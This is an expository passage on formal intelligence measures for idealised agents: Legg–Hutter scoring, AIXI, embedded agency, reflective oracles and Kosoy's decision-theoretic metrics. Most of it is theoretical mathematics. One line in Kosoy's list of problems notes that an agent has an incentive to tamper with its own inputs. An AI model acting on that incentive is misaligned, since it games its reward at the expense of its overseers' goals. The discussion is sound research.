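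If the score is read literally, a human-level system and a superhuman one may not differ much in score, because it depends so heavily on simple environments and on the reference machine. The non-literal reading avoids this problem, but then the definitions of AGI and ASI rest entirely on comparisons with people. Using the score adds the claim that systems can be ranked, that the ranking has a top, and that systems can keep rising in it. In support, Genewein and colleagues cite algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve with more computation, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. They also expect uneven progress on particular tasks, even if the score rises smoothly.

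They warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with a prior and no data. Its proper counterpart is a model's architecture together with its training procedure, scored on average reward over a whole lifetime, including the mistakes made while learning. A trained model has already been through that learning period. If a lock has 1,024 possible codes, a model whose training data included the right one can open it at once, while AIXI may need hundreds of attempts. This shows only that the model had more information. A fair comparison requires conditioning AIXI on the same training data, including the code.

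By this standard, AIQ compares learning algorithms, because its agents start each trial with no experience of the environment. C-test ONE compares models already trained on text, and it measures difficulty by what another model learned in training.

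## Scoring an agent that is part of its environment

Reading the missing probability as death gives a value to a history that stops, but doesn't explain how something in the world could stop the agent. In the Legg–Hutter score, the agent is a policy outside the world, and the probability of a history is a product of two separate kinds of factor:

$$\pi(a_1)\;\mu(e_1\mid a_1)\;\pi(a_2\mid a_1e_1)\;\mu(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)\cdots$$

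The environment $\mu$ determines the percepts, and nothing it does can change the rule $\pi$. The score therefore makes three assumptions:

- **Thinking is free.** Two programs that compute the same policy get the same score, even if one needs a microsecond per action and the other a thousand years. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that AIXI itself would compute forever and never act.
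- **Nothing can damage the agent.** The environment can withhold all reward, but the agent follows the same policy at step one million as at step 1.
- **The agent's code affects the world only through its actions.** Nobody in the environment can read or copy the code, and running it uses no electricity.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast an agent that is part of its environment with someone playing a video game. The player sees only the screen, touches only the controller, can hold every possible game in mind, and never has to think about their own brain. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and made of the same materials, so the world can change it and it can also change itself.

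### The anvil problem

Suppose an AIXI-like agent can pull a rope that drops an anvil on the computer running it. The forum post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* uses the term "Duality (Anvil) problem" to mean that nothing in the modelled world can break the agent. Every environment in Legg and Hutter's class sends percepts and accepts actions forever, so none of them can end the agent's experience by destroying it.

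AIXI's own class of environments is wider and includes programs that stop. Even an environment that never stops can imitate damage. It can give no reward after the anvil falls, or it can ignore the agent's later actions and continue as if a broken robot had acted. So AIXI can represent the danger, but it may be unable to learn about it in time.

For example, suppose leaving the rope alone earns 0.5 per step. Pulling it earns 1 per step under a "safe" hypothesis, but only a single reward of 1 under a "fatal" one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step carries a tenth of the total weight, so pulling is worth 1 if safe and 0.1 if fatal. An agent that gives the safe hypothesis probability $p$ values pulling at $0.1+0.9p$, so it pulls if $p$ exceeds 4/9.

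Both hypotheses predict the same percepts until the agent pulls the rope, so experience before then can't change their relative weights. Watching anvils crush other computers doesn't help if both hypotheses predict that too. The agent pulls the rope if the program for the safe hypothesis is one bit shorter ($p=2/3$) but not if it is one bit longer ($p=1/3$), so the choice of reference machine can decide whether the agent survives.

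AIXI also learns little from minor damage. Its mixture predicts percepts from actions but doesn't assign probabilities to the actions themselves. If a blow makes the robot press the wrong buttons for ten steps, AIXI treats those presses like any other actions and doesn't use the fact that it hadn't planned them as evidence.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI's own behaviour in this way, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the first AIXI's hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that the usual guarantee that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth therefore doesn't apply when two AIXIs interact. The Legg–Hutter score doesn't cover this case because it uses only computable environments.

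Limiting the agent's computing power leaves a similar problem. An agent that simulates every program for 1,000 steps takes far more than 1,000 steps itself, so its simulations can't cover its own computation. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines rationality through an agent much larger than the world it has to learn about. They stress that their concern isn't whether the real world is computable.

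Solomonoff's predictor does at most a constant amount worse than any hypothesis in its class, whatever the data and even if none of the hypotheses is true. But its beliefs may never settle on one hypothesis. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time, and starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of three quarters by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. The odds are therefore 81 to 1 in favour of three quarters when heads are four ahead, and 81 to 1 against when tails are four ahead. Both situations recur forever, so the agent keeps switching between being nearly certain of one hypothesis and nearly certain of the other. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is in the class.

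### A program placed in the world

Orseau and Ring, who also devised the delusion box, wanted a measure for agents that the world computes and can change. They start by combining the Legg–Hutter score with Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality" of 1995, which looks for the best program for a given computer. An agent then has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computing steps per interaction. If it doesn't finish in time, a default action replaces its choice. The agent outputs a new version of its own program along with each action, so it can rewrite itself. Two further steps bring it into the world:

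| Stage | What runs the code | What can change the code |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying agent with limited resources | an outside computer with a limit on time and memory | the agent |
| Space-embedded agent | an outside computer with no limit | the environment, after the agent proposes a new version |
| Space-time-embedded agent | the environment | the environment |

In the space-embedded version, the environment can write anything into the agent's memory, including what the agent would otherwise have observed, so separate channels for actions and observations are unnecessary. An agent can predict, for example, that its owners will replace its code with a faster version.

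This version also rules out asymptotic optimality. For every agent, there is an environment that recognises that agent's code and always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Thompson sampling's guarantee depends on the environment being unable to read the agent's code.

In the final version, let $s_1$ be the string of bits that the designer places in the world, and $s_t$ the contents of that part of the world at step $t$. Orseau and Ring define

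$$V(s_{1:t-1})=\sum_{s_t}\rho(s_t\mid s_{1:t-1})\big[\gamma_t\,u(s_{1:t})+V(s_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ are a discount function. The score of the initial program is $V(s_1)$, the total discounted utility to expect after placing it in the world. The best program is

$$s_1^*=\arg\max_{|s_1|\le\ell}V(s_1)$$

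Without the length limit $\ell$, the best initial program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring describe the limit as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. It applies only to the initial program, so the agent can grow later. The environment determines how fast the code runs, so no separate time limit is needed.

They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose $\rho$ gives equal probability to an empty world and to one in which a glider arrives at the fourth step, and each of the first ten steps has a weight of 0.1.

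| Initial program | Length | Empty world | World with a glider | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart only | 40 bits | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Heart and a dodging routine that takes six steps | 90 bits | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Heart and a dodging routine that takes two steps | 120 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a limit of 100 bits, no program in the table scores above 0.65. With a limit of 130 bits, the fast routine is best. The slow routine would find the same way to dodge, but the glider destroys it first. If the two routines compute the same policy, they tie on the Legg–Hutter score.

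This framework scores any agent that fits into the initial bits and also defines an ideal one. Since only finitely many programs are short enough, a best one always exists. With a limit of 20 bits, there are about two million candidates. Finding the best may require an uncomputable calculation, but the result is an ordinary finite program.

The agent doesn't need to represent the utility function, because the designer uses it only to judge the outcome. The agent's boundary can also disappear after the first step. The heart may drift away from its original cells, or the utility function may count live cells across the whole grid. Orseau and Ring therefore leave open which part of the world is the agent, though their framework lets people discuss the question.

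### Is the framework too general?

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* objects that the framework seems too general unless something constrains $\rho$. The formula doesn't require the environment to run $s_1$ as a program, so the environment could treat the bits as a picture or erase them.

Two choices of $\rho$ show how serious this is. In the first, the heart survives forever if $s_1$ is one particular string and dies at once otherwise. That string scores the maximum and all others score 0, even if some of them are programs that behave identically. In the second, the world scrambles the initial program at random, as the indifference prior scrambles an agent's actions. All programs of the same length then tie, provided that the utility depends only on later states.

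The Legg–Hutter score has similar problems with contrived reference machines, but it guarantees that agents with the same policy get the same score, while Orseau and Ring's formula does not. Using a universal mixture for $\rho$ wouldn't solve this, because it contains both kinds of world and the reference machine determines their weights.

A very narrow $\rho$ causes a different problem. If gliders are the only danger and always come from the left, a wall of inert cells might score as high as any dodging routine. The score would be accurate, but few people would call the wall intelligent.

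Orseau and Ring suggest making $\rho$ a universal mixture biased by everything we know about the world, but add that they "greatly lack insight" into what $\rho$ should be. The objection is therefore correct about the general formula, which becomes a measure only once someone supplies the physics, the utility function and the discount weights. The scores are exact for a fully specified cellular automaton. The forum post also proposes its own metrics, in which a tentative model of physics constrains the mixture.

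Demski and Garrabrant object instead that the framework relies on a superintelligent designer who views reality from outside and chooses which agent to put in it. An embedded agent can't view reality from outside. Their "five-and-ten problem" shows why this matters. A program can take a \$5 or a \$10 note, and knows its own code and its world's code. It searches for a proof that taking \$5 pays more, then takes \$5 if it finds one and \$10 if it doesn't. Let $P$ be the sentence "If I take \$5, I get \$5, and if I take \$10, I get nothing."

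1. If the program finds a proof of $P$, it takes \$5.
2. It then doesn't take \$10, so the second half of $P$ is true, because in logic a false condition implies anything.
3. The program can therefore prove that if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove this about a sentence, it can prove the sentence itself.

With enough time to search, the program proves $P$ and takes \$5. Orseau and Ring's score handles this case easily, because running the world with this program yields \$5, while running it with a program that takes the larger note yields \$10. Orseau and Ring accept that their framework avoids self-reference by judging each program on its results. That is a reasonable way to score agents, but it doesn't explain how an agent inside the world should reason about its own choices.

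Agents that rewrite themselves have a related problem. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied it in Orseau and Ring's setting. Using a model based on formal logic, they showed that a naive design can let an agent put off an important task forever. For example, each version might leave the task to the next because it trusts that version to do it. Such an agent would score lower if the utility depended on the task, but the designer couldn't tell from the score how to fix the agent.

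### Predicting one's own actions

A less drastic change keeps AIXI but lets it treat its own actions as part of the world it predicts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct ways to do this, which researchers had usually assumed, without proof, would fail.

One way to model such an agent is to add a separate mixture over policies, so that the agent is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, does this. But if the prior treats the policy and the environment as independent, the agent's actions give it no evidence about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that the environment part of such a prior is the ordinary universal mixture, up to a constant factor.

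Joint AIXI drops the assumption of independence. It applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole series of actions and percepts, then chooses the action with the best expected future. A hypothesis therefore also gains weight when it correctly predicts the agent's actions. Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In the first, the agent presses the left button 90 per cent of the time and only the left button gives a reward. In the second, the same is true of the right button. Ordinary AIXI doesn't learn from its own actions, so it gives either button a 50 per cent chance of reward. Joint AIXI reasons that if it presses left, it is probably in the first universe, so left has a 90 per cent chance of reward. The same reasoning gives right a 90 per cent chance too. Joint AIXI is thus using a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would most like to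 learn it had taken.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's mixture can fail in a trivial environment where the reward equals the action, which is 0 or 1. For a certain infinite series of actions, the probability it assigns to the next reward matching the action does not converge to 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards shrinks to zero. The ordinary mixture includes this environment as a hypothesis, so the probability it assigns to the correct rewards never falls below that hypothesis's weight.

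The result assumes that an adversary picks an uncomputable series of actions. Wyeth and Hutter allow this because joint AIXI's actions also come from a process outside its hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a series, so they have shown only that its predictor can fail.

With Solomonoff's normalisation, the joint mixture eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment in the class, even if an adversary picks the actions. This result seems unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. Another version of the mixture uses each hypothesis about the whole universe to predict percepts, but changes the hypothesis's weight only when percepts arrive. It gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it.

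Joint AIXI is an ideal agent rather than a measure of intelligence, but one could score any policy by its value in the joint mixture. The calculation would still assume that the policy picks every future action. The mixture might come to predict that blows to the head change the agent's behaviour, but that prediction would not affect the plan.

### Reflective oracles

An agent has more difficulty including itself among its hypotheses when other agents do the same. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can read and correctly predict each other, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the result and chosen differently. If each runs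 the other's code to predict it, neither ever finishes. A device that decides whether ordinary programs halt doesn't help, because it can't answer questions about programs that use the device.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves use the oracle. Given a program $M$ that outputs 0 or 1, and a number $p$, it must return 1 if $M$ outputs 1 with a probability above $p$, and 0 if that probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. This avoids a paradox when a program queries the oracle about its own output with $p=1/2$ and then outputs the opposite of the answer. The oracle returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 half of the time, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

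An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

where $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ are the expected utilities of the actions, between 0 and 1. The agent then asks whether this probability is above one half, and takes the answer as its action. If action 0 earns \$20 and action 1 earns \$15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, the probability is 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the \$20.

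In matching pennies, suppose the second player were more likely to play heads. The oracle would make the first player always choose heads, and the second would then always choose tails, contradicting the assumption. Supposing that tails is more likely leads to a similar contradiction, so both players choose heads with a probability of exactly one half. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

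*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applies this to learning agents. A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives a positive probability to what the other agents actually do. This is hard to arrange because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the agents it considers. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one small class that works contains only players who cooperate until a fixed step or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The class no longer works if it also includes a player who copies the opponent's last move, because the best response is then outside the class.

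Their solution is the class of all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. The Bayesian mixture over this class is itself in the class, and a program with the oracle can compute the best policy for it. The class therefore includes worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. They also construct a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, whereas AIXI is guaranteed to be limit-computable only if a margin of error is allowed. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated.

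Agents with a grain of truth can still play badly if they don't know the game. Suppose one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two rounds out of three but could win every round by always playing heads. Leike and colleagues show that certain dogmatic priors keep both players in these patterns forever. If all the agents use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that their play is close to a Nash equilibrium tends to 1.

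The agents still have unlimited computing power, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that it is unclear how this model would treat a self-improving agent. All the players must also use the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, concedes that this requirement is hard to justify. The anvil problem also remains, since the environment can contain copies of the agent but can't alter the policy that picks the agent's own actions.

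Reflective oracles were designed to define ideal agents, but they would also allow a wider version of the Legg–Hutter score, a weighted sum over every environment that can be computed with the oracle. This score would depend on the oracle as well as the reference machine. Suppose an environment contains two ideal agents who each choose left or right and get a reward if their choices match, while a third agent gets a reward for guessing which side they choose. Matching on either side is an equilibrium, and the oracle determines which one occurs, so a third agent that always guesses "left" gets the full reward with one oracle and nothing with another.

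### Universes that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, combines joint prediction with agents that can reason about their equals. Each hypothesis is a universe, a single rule that gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. The agent keeps a mixture $\rho$ over universes. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, it replaces the mixture's predictions of its own actions and keeps the predictions of percepts:

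$$\rho^{\pi}(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\;\rho(e_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)$$

Here $h_{k-1}$ is the history before step $k$. The policy with the highest value is the "embedded best response". The formula requires $\rho$ to give every action a positive probability after every history. Otherwise, the agent would divide by zero when it considers an action it is certain not to take. Including a universe that behaves completely at random prevents this.

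Joint AIXI uses the same kind of evidential reasoning but isn't in its own hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem by extending reflective oracles to universes. They also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can use. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth, even when other agents are learning about it at the same time.

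A simplicity prior makes such agents expect others to resemble them. If two different agents each take 1,000 bits to describe, describing both takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of the same agent takes only a little over 1,000. The prior therefore gives far more weight to a universe with two copies, so the agent's own choice is evidence about what the others will choose.

This can change how it plays the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that expects the other player to make the same choice with probability $q$ values cooperating at $3q$ and defecting at $q+5(1-q)$, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7. Two identical copies would cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria to describe this behaviour. They prove that agents with a grain of truth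 come to play strategies that are nearly the best by their own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the other agents are to them.

A hypothesis can now describe an anvil that changes the agent's behaviour, because the universe also produces the agent's actions. But the embedded best response replaces the actions the hypothesis predicts with planned ones at every future step, so the plan assumes the agent stays in control after the anvil falls.

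The paper defines ideal responses and equilibria, not an intelligence score. The value of $\rho^\pi$ exists for any policy, so it could serve as a score, but the ranking of policies would then depend on the decision theory used. If $q=0.9$, cooperating scores 2.7 and defecting scores 1.4. Causal decision theory doesn't treat one's own choice as evidence about the other player. Under that theory, if the other player has a 50 per cent chance of cooperating, cooperating scores 1.5 and defecting scores 3.

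## Scores that treat the agent's program as a decision

Decision theory also matters when scoring a program placed in the world. In forum posts from 2013 and 2014, Vanessa Kosoy proposed measuring a program's intelligence by how good a decision it would be to load that program into a given machine. The decision could be a programmer's choice of code for a robot. Kosoy also applied the idea to natural selection, treating human DNA as its "decision".

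Kosoy signed these posts "Squark". On the Effective Altruism Forum, Squark lists "Forecasting using incomplete models" as one of her papers, and MIRI (2018) names Vanessa Kosoy as the paper's author. The posts are early work on naturalized induction, which is learning by an agent that is part of the world it learns about. Kosoy returned to the subject in November 2021 with a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism.

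### Five problems with the Legg–Hutter score

In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy lists five problems with Legg and Hutter's measure:

- Efficiency: the measure sets no limit on the agent's computing resources.
- Duality: nothing in the environment can damage the agent, which is the anvil problem.
- Ontology: utility depends on the agent's actions and observations, not on the state of the universe, so the agent has a reason to tamper with its own inputs.
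- Degeneracy: for some utility functions, a trivial agent is optimal. If the goal is to print zeros, a program that prints zeros for ever is perfect, although it has no model of the world.
- Verifiability: nobody with limited computing power can measure the score.

Kosoy presents the degeneracy and verifiability problems as her own observations. Her argument for verifiability is that natural selection produced human intelligence with limited resources, so limited resources must be enough to measure intelligence. They are not enough for the Legg–Hutter score, because testing an agent in a randomly chosen environment requires running the environment's program, and the average running time is infinite. The longest running time of a halting $n$-bit program grows faster than any computable function of $n$, so a weight of $2^{-n}$ can't keep the average finite.

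The argument from evolution supports a weaker conclusion than Kosoy draws. Natural selection produced intelligence by selecting for reproductive success in one world, which shows only that some useful stand-in for intelligence is easy to measure. Kosoy also considers the possibility that intelligence is easy to measure but almost impossible to find. Evolution would then have succeeded by luck, and we would know about it only because we are its result. In that case, engineers might be unable to build an AI without using the human brain as a template.

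### A prior that includes the machine

A simple solution to the efficiency problem is to have the machine act on whatever is in its output register at the end of each fixed cycle, so a program that computes for too long gets a lower score. This is similar to Orseau and Ring's limit on computing steps.

For the duality problem, Kosoy starts from Orseau and Ring's program placed in the world, but restricts the universes that the program might be in. She assumes a tentative model of physics, which includes at least the rules by which the agent's hardware works, and a learning time $t$, which represents the amount of evidence for the model. She calls the resulting prior quasi-Solomonoff. Its construction depends on the type of model:

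- A constraint model says only which changes of state are possible. The prior is the Solomonoff prior with every universe removed that breaks the rules during the first $t$ steps.
- A complete model gives a probability for every next state. It governs the first $t$ steps, and the Solomonoff prior governs the rest.
- A dynamics model gives the laws of motion but not the initial state. One draws one universe from the Solomonoff prior, uses its initial state to draw another from the laws of motion, and keeps only the pairs that agree for the first $t$ steps.

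The result resembles the beliefs of someone who has watched the machine obey its rules for $t$ steps. The rules can still fail later, so an anvil can destroy the machine.

Kosoy argues that this prior also reduces the importance of the reference machine. Few short programs agree with a detailed model for long, so most of the weight goes to longer programs, where differences between machines matter less. She recommends using as detailed a model and as simple a reference machine as possible. Such a prior should help with contrived machines that favour some very short program. It wouldn't help with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, because the environment with the threat of hell and the ordinary mixture can agree with the model equally well for the first $t$ steps.

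### One score for each decision theory

Once we treat the program as a decision, we need a theory of good decisions. A standard test of such theories is the two-box problem (Newcomb's problem). A reliable predictor prepares two boxes, and the agent can take either the large box alone or both. The small box always contains a prize worth 0.1. The large box contains a prize worth 0.9 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

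Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the large box, because an agent that does so can expect that box to contain 0.9, while an agent that takes both can expect it to contain 0.1. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the agent's choice can't change what the boxes already contain, and the small box adds 0.1 in either case.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends the policy that is best under the agent's prior, before the agent has observed anything. It agrees with evidential decision theory about the two boxes but not about counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for \$100. On heads, it pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the coin lands tails, paying only loses \$100, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend refusing. UDT recommends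 paying because, before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $(10{,}000-100)/2=\$4{,}950$.

Each theory gives a different score for a program $q$. The evidential score is the expected utility given that the machine contains $q$ at time $t$. For the causal score, Kosoy imagines a "divine intervention" that writes $q$ into the machine at time $t$ and leaves the past unchanged. An updateless score should keep the prior weights of the universes and depend on what would follow in each one if its machine contained $q$.

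Two examples show how the scores differ. In the first, a rich world and a poor world are equally likely. Utility is 0.8 in the rich world and 0.2 in the poor one, and a useful program in the machine adds 0.1 in either. Programmers load an idle program 90 per cent of the time in the rich world and 10 per cent in the poor one, and otherwise load the useful program. In the second example, a perfect predictor fills the two boxes before anyone loads a program. Each program has a prior probability of one half.

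| Example | Program | Evidential score | Causal score | Updateless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and poor worlds | Idle | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rich and poor worlds | Useful | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two boxes | Takes the large box | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Two boxes | Takes both boxes | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The evidential score ranks the idle program above the useful one because the idle program's presence suggests a rich world, although the useful program does better in both worlds. The causal score favours the program that takes both boxes, although that program always finds the large box empty. If the predictor filled the boxes after reading the loaded program, the intervention would come before the prediction, and the causal score, like the evidential score, would favour taking only the large box.

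Defenders of causal decision theory wouldn't regard the causal ranking as a fault, because they say the predictor rewards irrational people. Using a score of this kind therefore means taking a side in a dispute about rational choice. Kosoy sides with UDT, which leaves her with a mathematical problem. If a machine in a deterministic universe contains the idle program, it is unclear what would follow if it contained the useful one instead.

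### Comparing two predictors of utility

Kosoy's 2013 proposal relies on limited computing time. The laws of a universe and the outcomes of its random events determine everything that happens there, including which program the machine contains, but working this out may take a long time. She compares two predictors of utility. The uninformed predictor receives the laws and the random outcomes, and the informed predictor also receives the machine's program. Each is the program with the smallest expected squared error among those that finish within $T$ steps.

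Suppose that in the two-box example, working out which program the machine contains takes a million steps, but working out the prize from a known program takes only a thousand. With 10,000 steps, the uninformed predictor estimates 0.5, the average over both programs. If the machine contains the program that takes only the large box, the informed predictor estimates 0.9, so knowing the program adds 0.4 to the estimated utility. With 100 steps, neither predictor can work out the prize, so the difference is zero. With two million, the difference is zero again because the uninformed predictor also estimates 0.9. Kosoy therefore chooses the time limit at which the difference is largest, which is long enough to predict the program's consequences but too short to predict the program itself.

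Kosoy doubted that it makes sense to compare this difference across programs, so she didn't use it as a score. She instead defined a maximally intelligent program as one that is the best choice given that the universe is of the kind that produces it. This definition refers to itself, and she didn't prove that any program satisfies it. It also gives no scores to programs that fall short of the maximum. She then tried a variant of evidential decision theory, and in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, from February 2014, she calls her earlier use of UDT unsatisfactory.

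### The innate model and the confidence time

The February 2014 score represents every universe as a sequence of natural numbers, one for each step. The tentative model of physics becomes the innate model $N$, a built-in description of how the agent's hardware works. For example, $N$ might describe a universal Turing machine with extra registers for its senses. It would then require the machine to follow its rules but not specify what the sensory registers contain. $N$ could also describe part of the environment, or a cellular automaton in which the agent is a group of cells.

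The agent can't trust $N$ completely, because then it would have nothing to learn about its own hardware. It can't start with no trust either, since nobody can program a machine without at least a guess about how it works. A positive number $t$, the confidence time, sets the timescale over which $N$ should hold. If a hypothesis $H$ takes $L(H)$ bits to describe and agrees with $N$ for $t(H)$ steps, its weight is

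$$w(H)=2^{-L(H)}\left(1-e^{-t(H)/t}\right)$$

Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. The table shows the weights of three hypotheses before this division.

| Hypothesis | $t=1$ | $t=10$ | $t=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits, breaks $N$ after 1 step | 0.000617 | 0.000093 | 0.0000097 |
| 10 bits, breaks $N$ after 20 steps | 0.000977 | 0.000844 | 0.000177 |
| 12 bits, never breaks $N$ | 0.000244 | 0.000244 | 0.000244 |

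Under the ordinary Solomonoff prior, each 10-bit hypothesis would have four times the weight of the 12-bit one. With $t=10$, the 12-bit hypothesis has 2.6 times the weight of the hypothesis that breaks $N$ after a single step.

Suppose one watches the machine for a random time, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean $t$, and discards every hypothesis that breaks $N$ during that time. The factor in brackets is the probability that $H$ is not discarded. In the 2013 version with a constraint model, the observation time was fixed at $t$. With $t=10$, a hypothesis that agreed with the model for only nine steps had a weight of zero, while one that agreed for ten kept its full weight.

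One commenter worried that a very short hypothesis that breaks $N$ at once, such as "the universe counts 1, 2, 3 and so on", might outweigh the truth indefinitely. Kosoy replied that the agent's data would refute it, and that a large enough $t$ suppresses all such hypotheses. But $t$ may have to be very large. For example, if the truth takes 30 bits, and a false hypothesis that agrees with $N$ for one step takes 10, the truth starts with more weight only if $t$ is above about a million.

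The same commenter asked how an agent whose innate model uses classical physics could discover quantum mechanics, which describes the world in a different format. Kosoy answered that a hypothesis has to predict the world as $N$ describes it. A quantum hypothesis therefore includes the quantum laws and a translation from them into classical events, and both count toward its length. Such a hypothesis can agree with $N$ for a long time because quantum mechanics reproduces classical behaviour for large objects.

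Kosoy also argues that the best program wouldn't believe it was a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms briefly by chance from random matter. A hypothesis that describes one has to state where in the universe it is, and this long address lowers the hypothesis's weight. If there are $2^{100}$ such brains, each address takes about 100 bits, but the $2^{100}$ tiny weights can still add up to a large total. The innate model $N$ reduces these weights further, because a Boltzmann brain soon falls apart and stops agreeing with $N$. With $t$ at one million, a hypothesis that agrees with $N$ for one step keeps only about a millionth of its original weight.

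### Probabilities for logical statements

Kosoy uses logical uncertainty to work out what would follow if a machine contained a program that it doesn't in fact contain. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* describes this as uncertainty about what one's beliefs imply, or about the results of computations. For example, most people would say the $10^{100}$th digit of π has a 50 per cent chance of being odd, although its value is fixed. Ordinary probability theory can't express this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes the reasoner knows every logical consequence of their beliefs.

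Kosoy's method, which she credits to another forum author, Benja, labels every statement in a formal system true or false by tossing a fair coin for each. It repeats all the tosses until the labels contain no contradiction of length $D$ or less, where $D$ is the depth of analysis. The probability $P_D(s)$ is the chance that the statement $s$ ends up labeled true.

For example, take the statements "A", "B" and "if A then B". They can be marked true or false in eight ways, and at depth 0 each statement has a probability of 1/2. At a depth great enough to find the contradictions among them, four of these ways remain. "If A then B" is true in three of the four, so its probability rises to 3/4, while "A" and "B" stay at 1/2. If both "A" and "if A then B" prove to be theorems at a greater depth, only one way remains, and "B" has a probability of 1.

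Every provable statement eventually reaches a probability of 1, and every refutable one reaches 0. Statements longer than $D$ stay at 1/2. The method extends to numbers between 0 and 1 through their binary digits. If the method has proved at the current depth that a number starts with the digits 1 and 0, but has proved nothing about the rest, the number's expected value is $1/2+0+1/8=0.625$.

To find the value of program $q$ in universe $H$, one counts only the results in which the statement "the machine in $H$ contains $q$" comes out true. This works even if the statement is false, as long as no contradiction of length $D$ or less refutes it. Kosoy uses the greatest depth $D$ at which the statement still has a positive probability. If the machine does contain $q$, there is no greatest depth, and the value is the limit of the estimates as $D$ grows.

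This gives the right answer in simple versions of the five-and-ten problem. The proof that taking the \$10 note earns \$10 is short. As long as "the program takes \$10" remains possible, the program earns \$10 in every result where that statement is true. The misleading proof that taking \$10 earns nothing requires first proving that the program takes \$5, and the calculation stops before that happens.

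The method relies on a program's consequences being easier to prove than its absence from the machine. Kosoy points out that her model of the two-box problem meets this condition. But in some universes, the machine's contents can be determined from the first few steps, while utility is produced only after a long history. A short proof then rules out every program but one, the calculation for the others stops early, and their values stay near 1/2 however good or bad they are. If such universes had much of the total weight, the score would barely distinguish between programs.

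### The February 2014 score

The score of a program is its average value over all hypotheses:

$$I(q)=\frac{\sum_H w(H)\;\mathbb{E}_{\max}\big[\,U(Y_H)\;\big|\;Q(Y_H)=q\,\big]}{\sum_H w(H)}$$

Here $Y_H$ is the universe that $H$ describes, $Q$ is a rule for reading the agent's program from a universe, $U$ is a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}_{\max}$ is the expected value at the greatest usable depth. The weights don't depend on $q$, so a program doesn't score higher for being common in rich worlds. In the two-box example, assuming that the machine contains $q$ also changes the prediction, provided a short proof connects the two.

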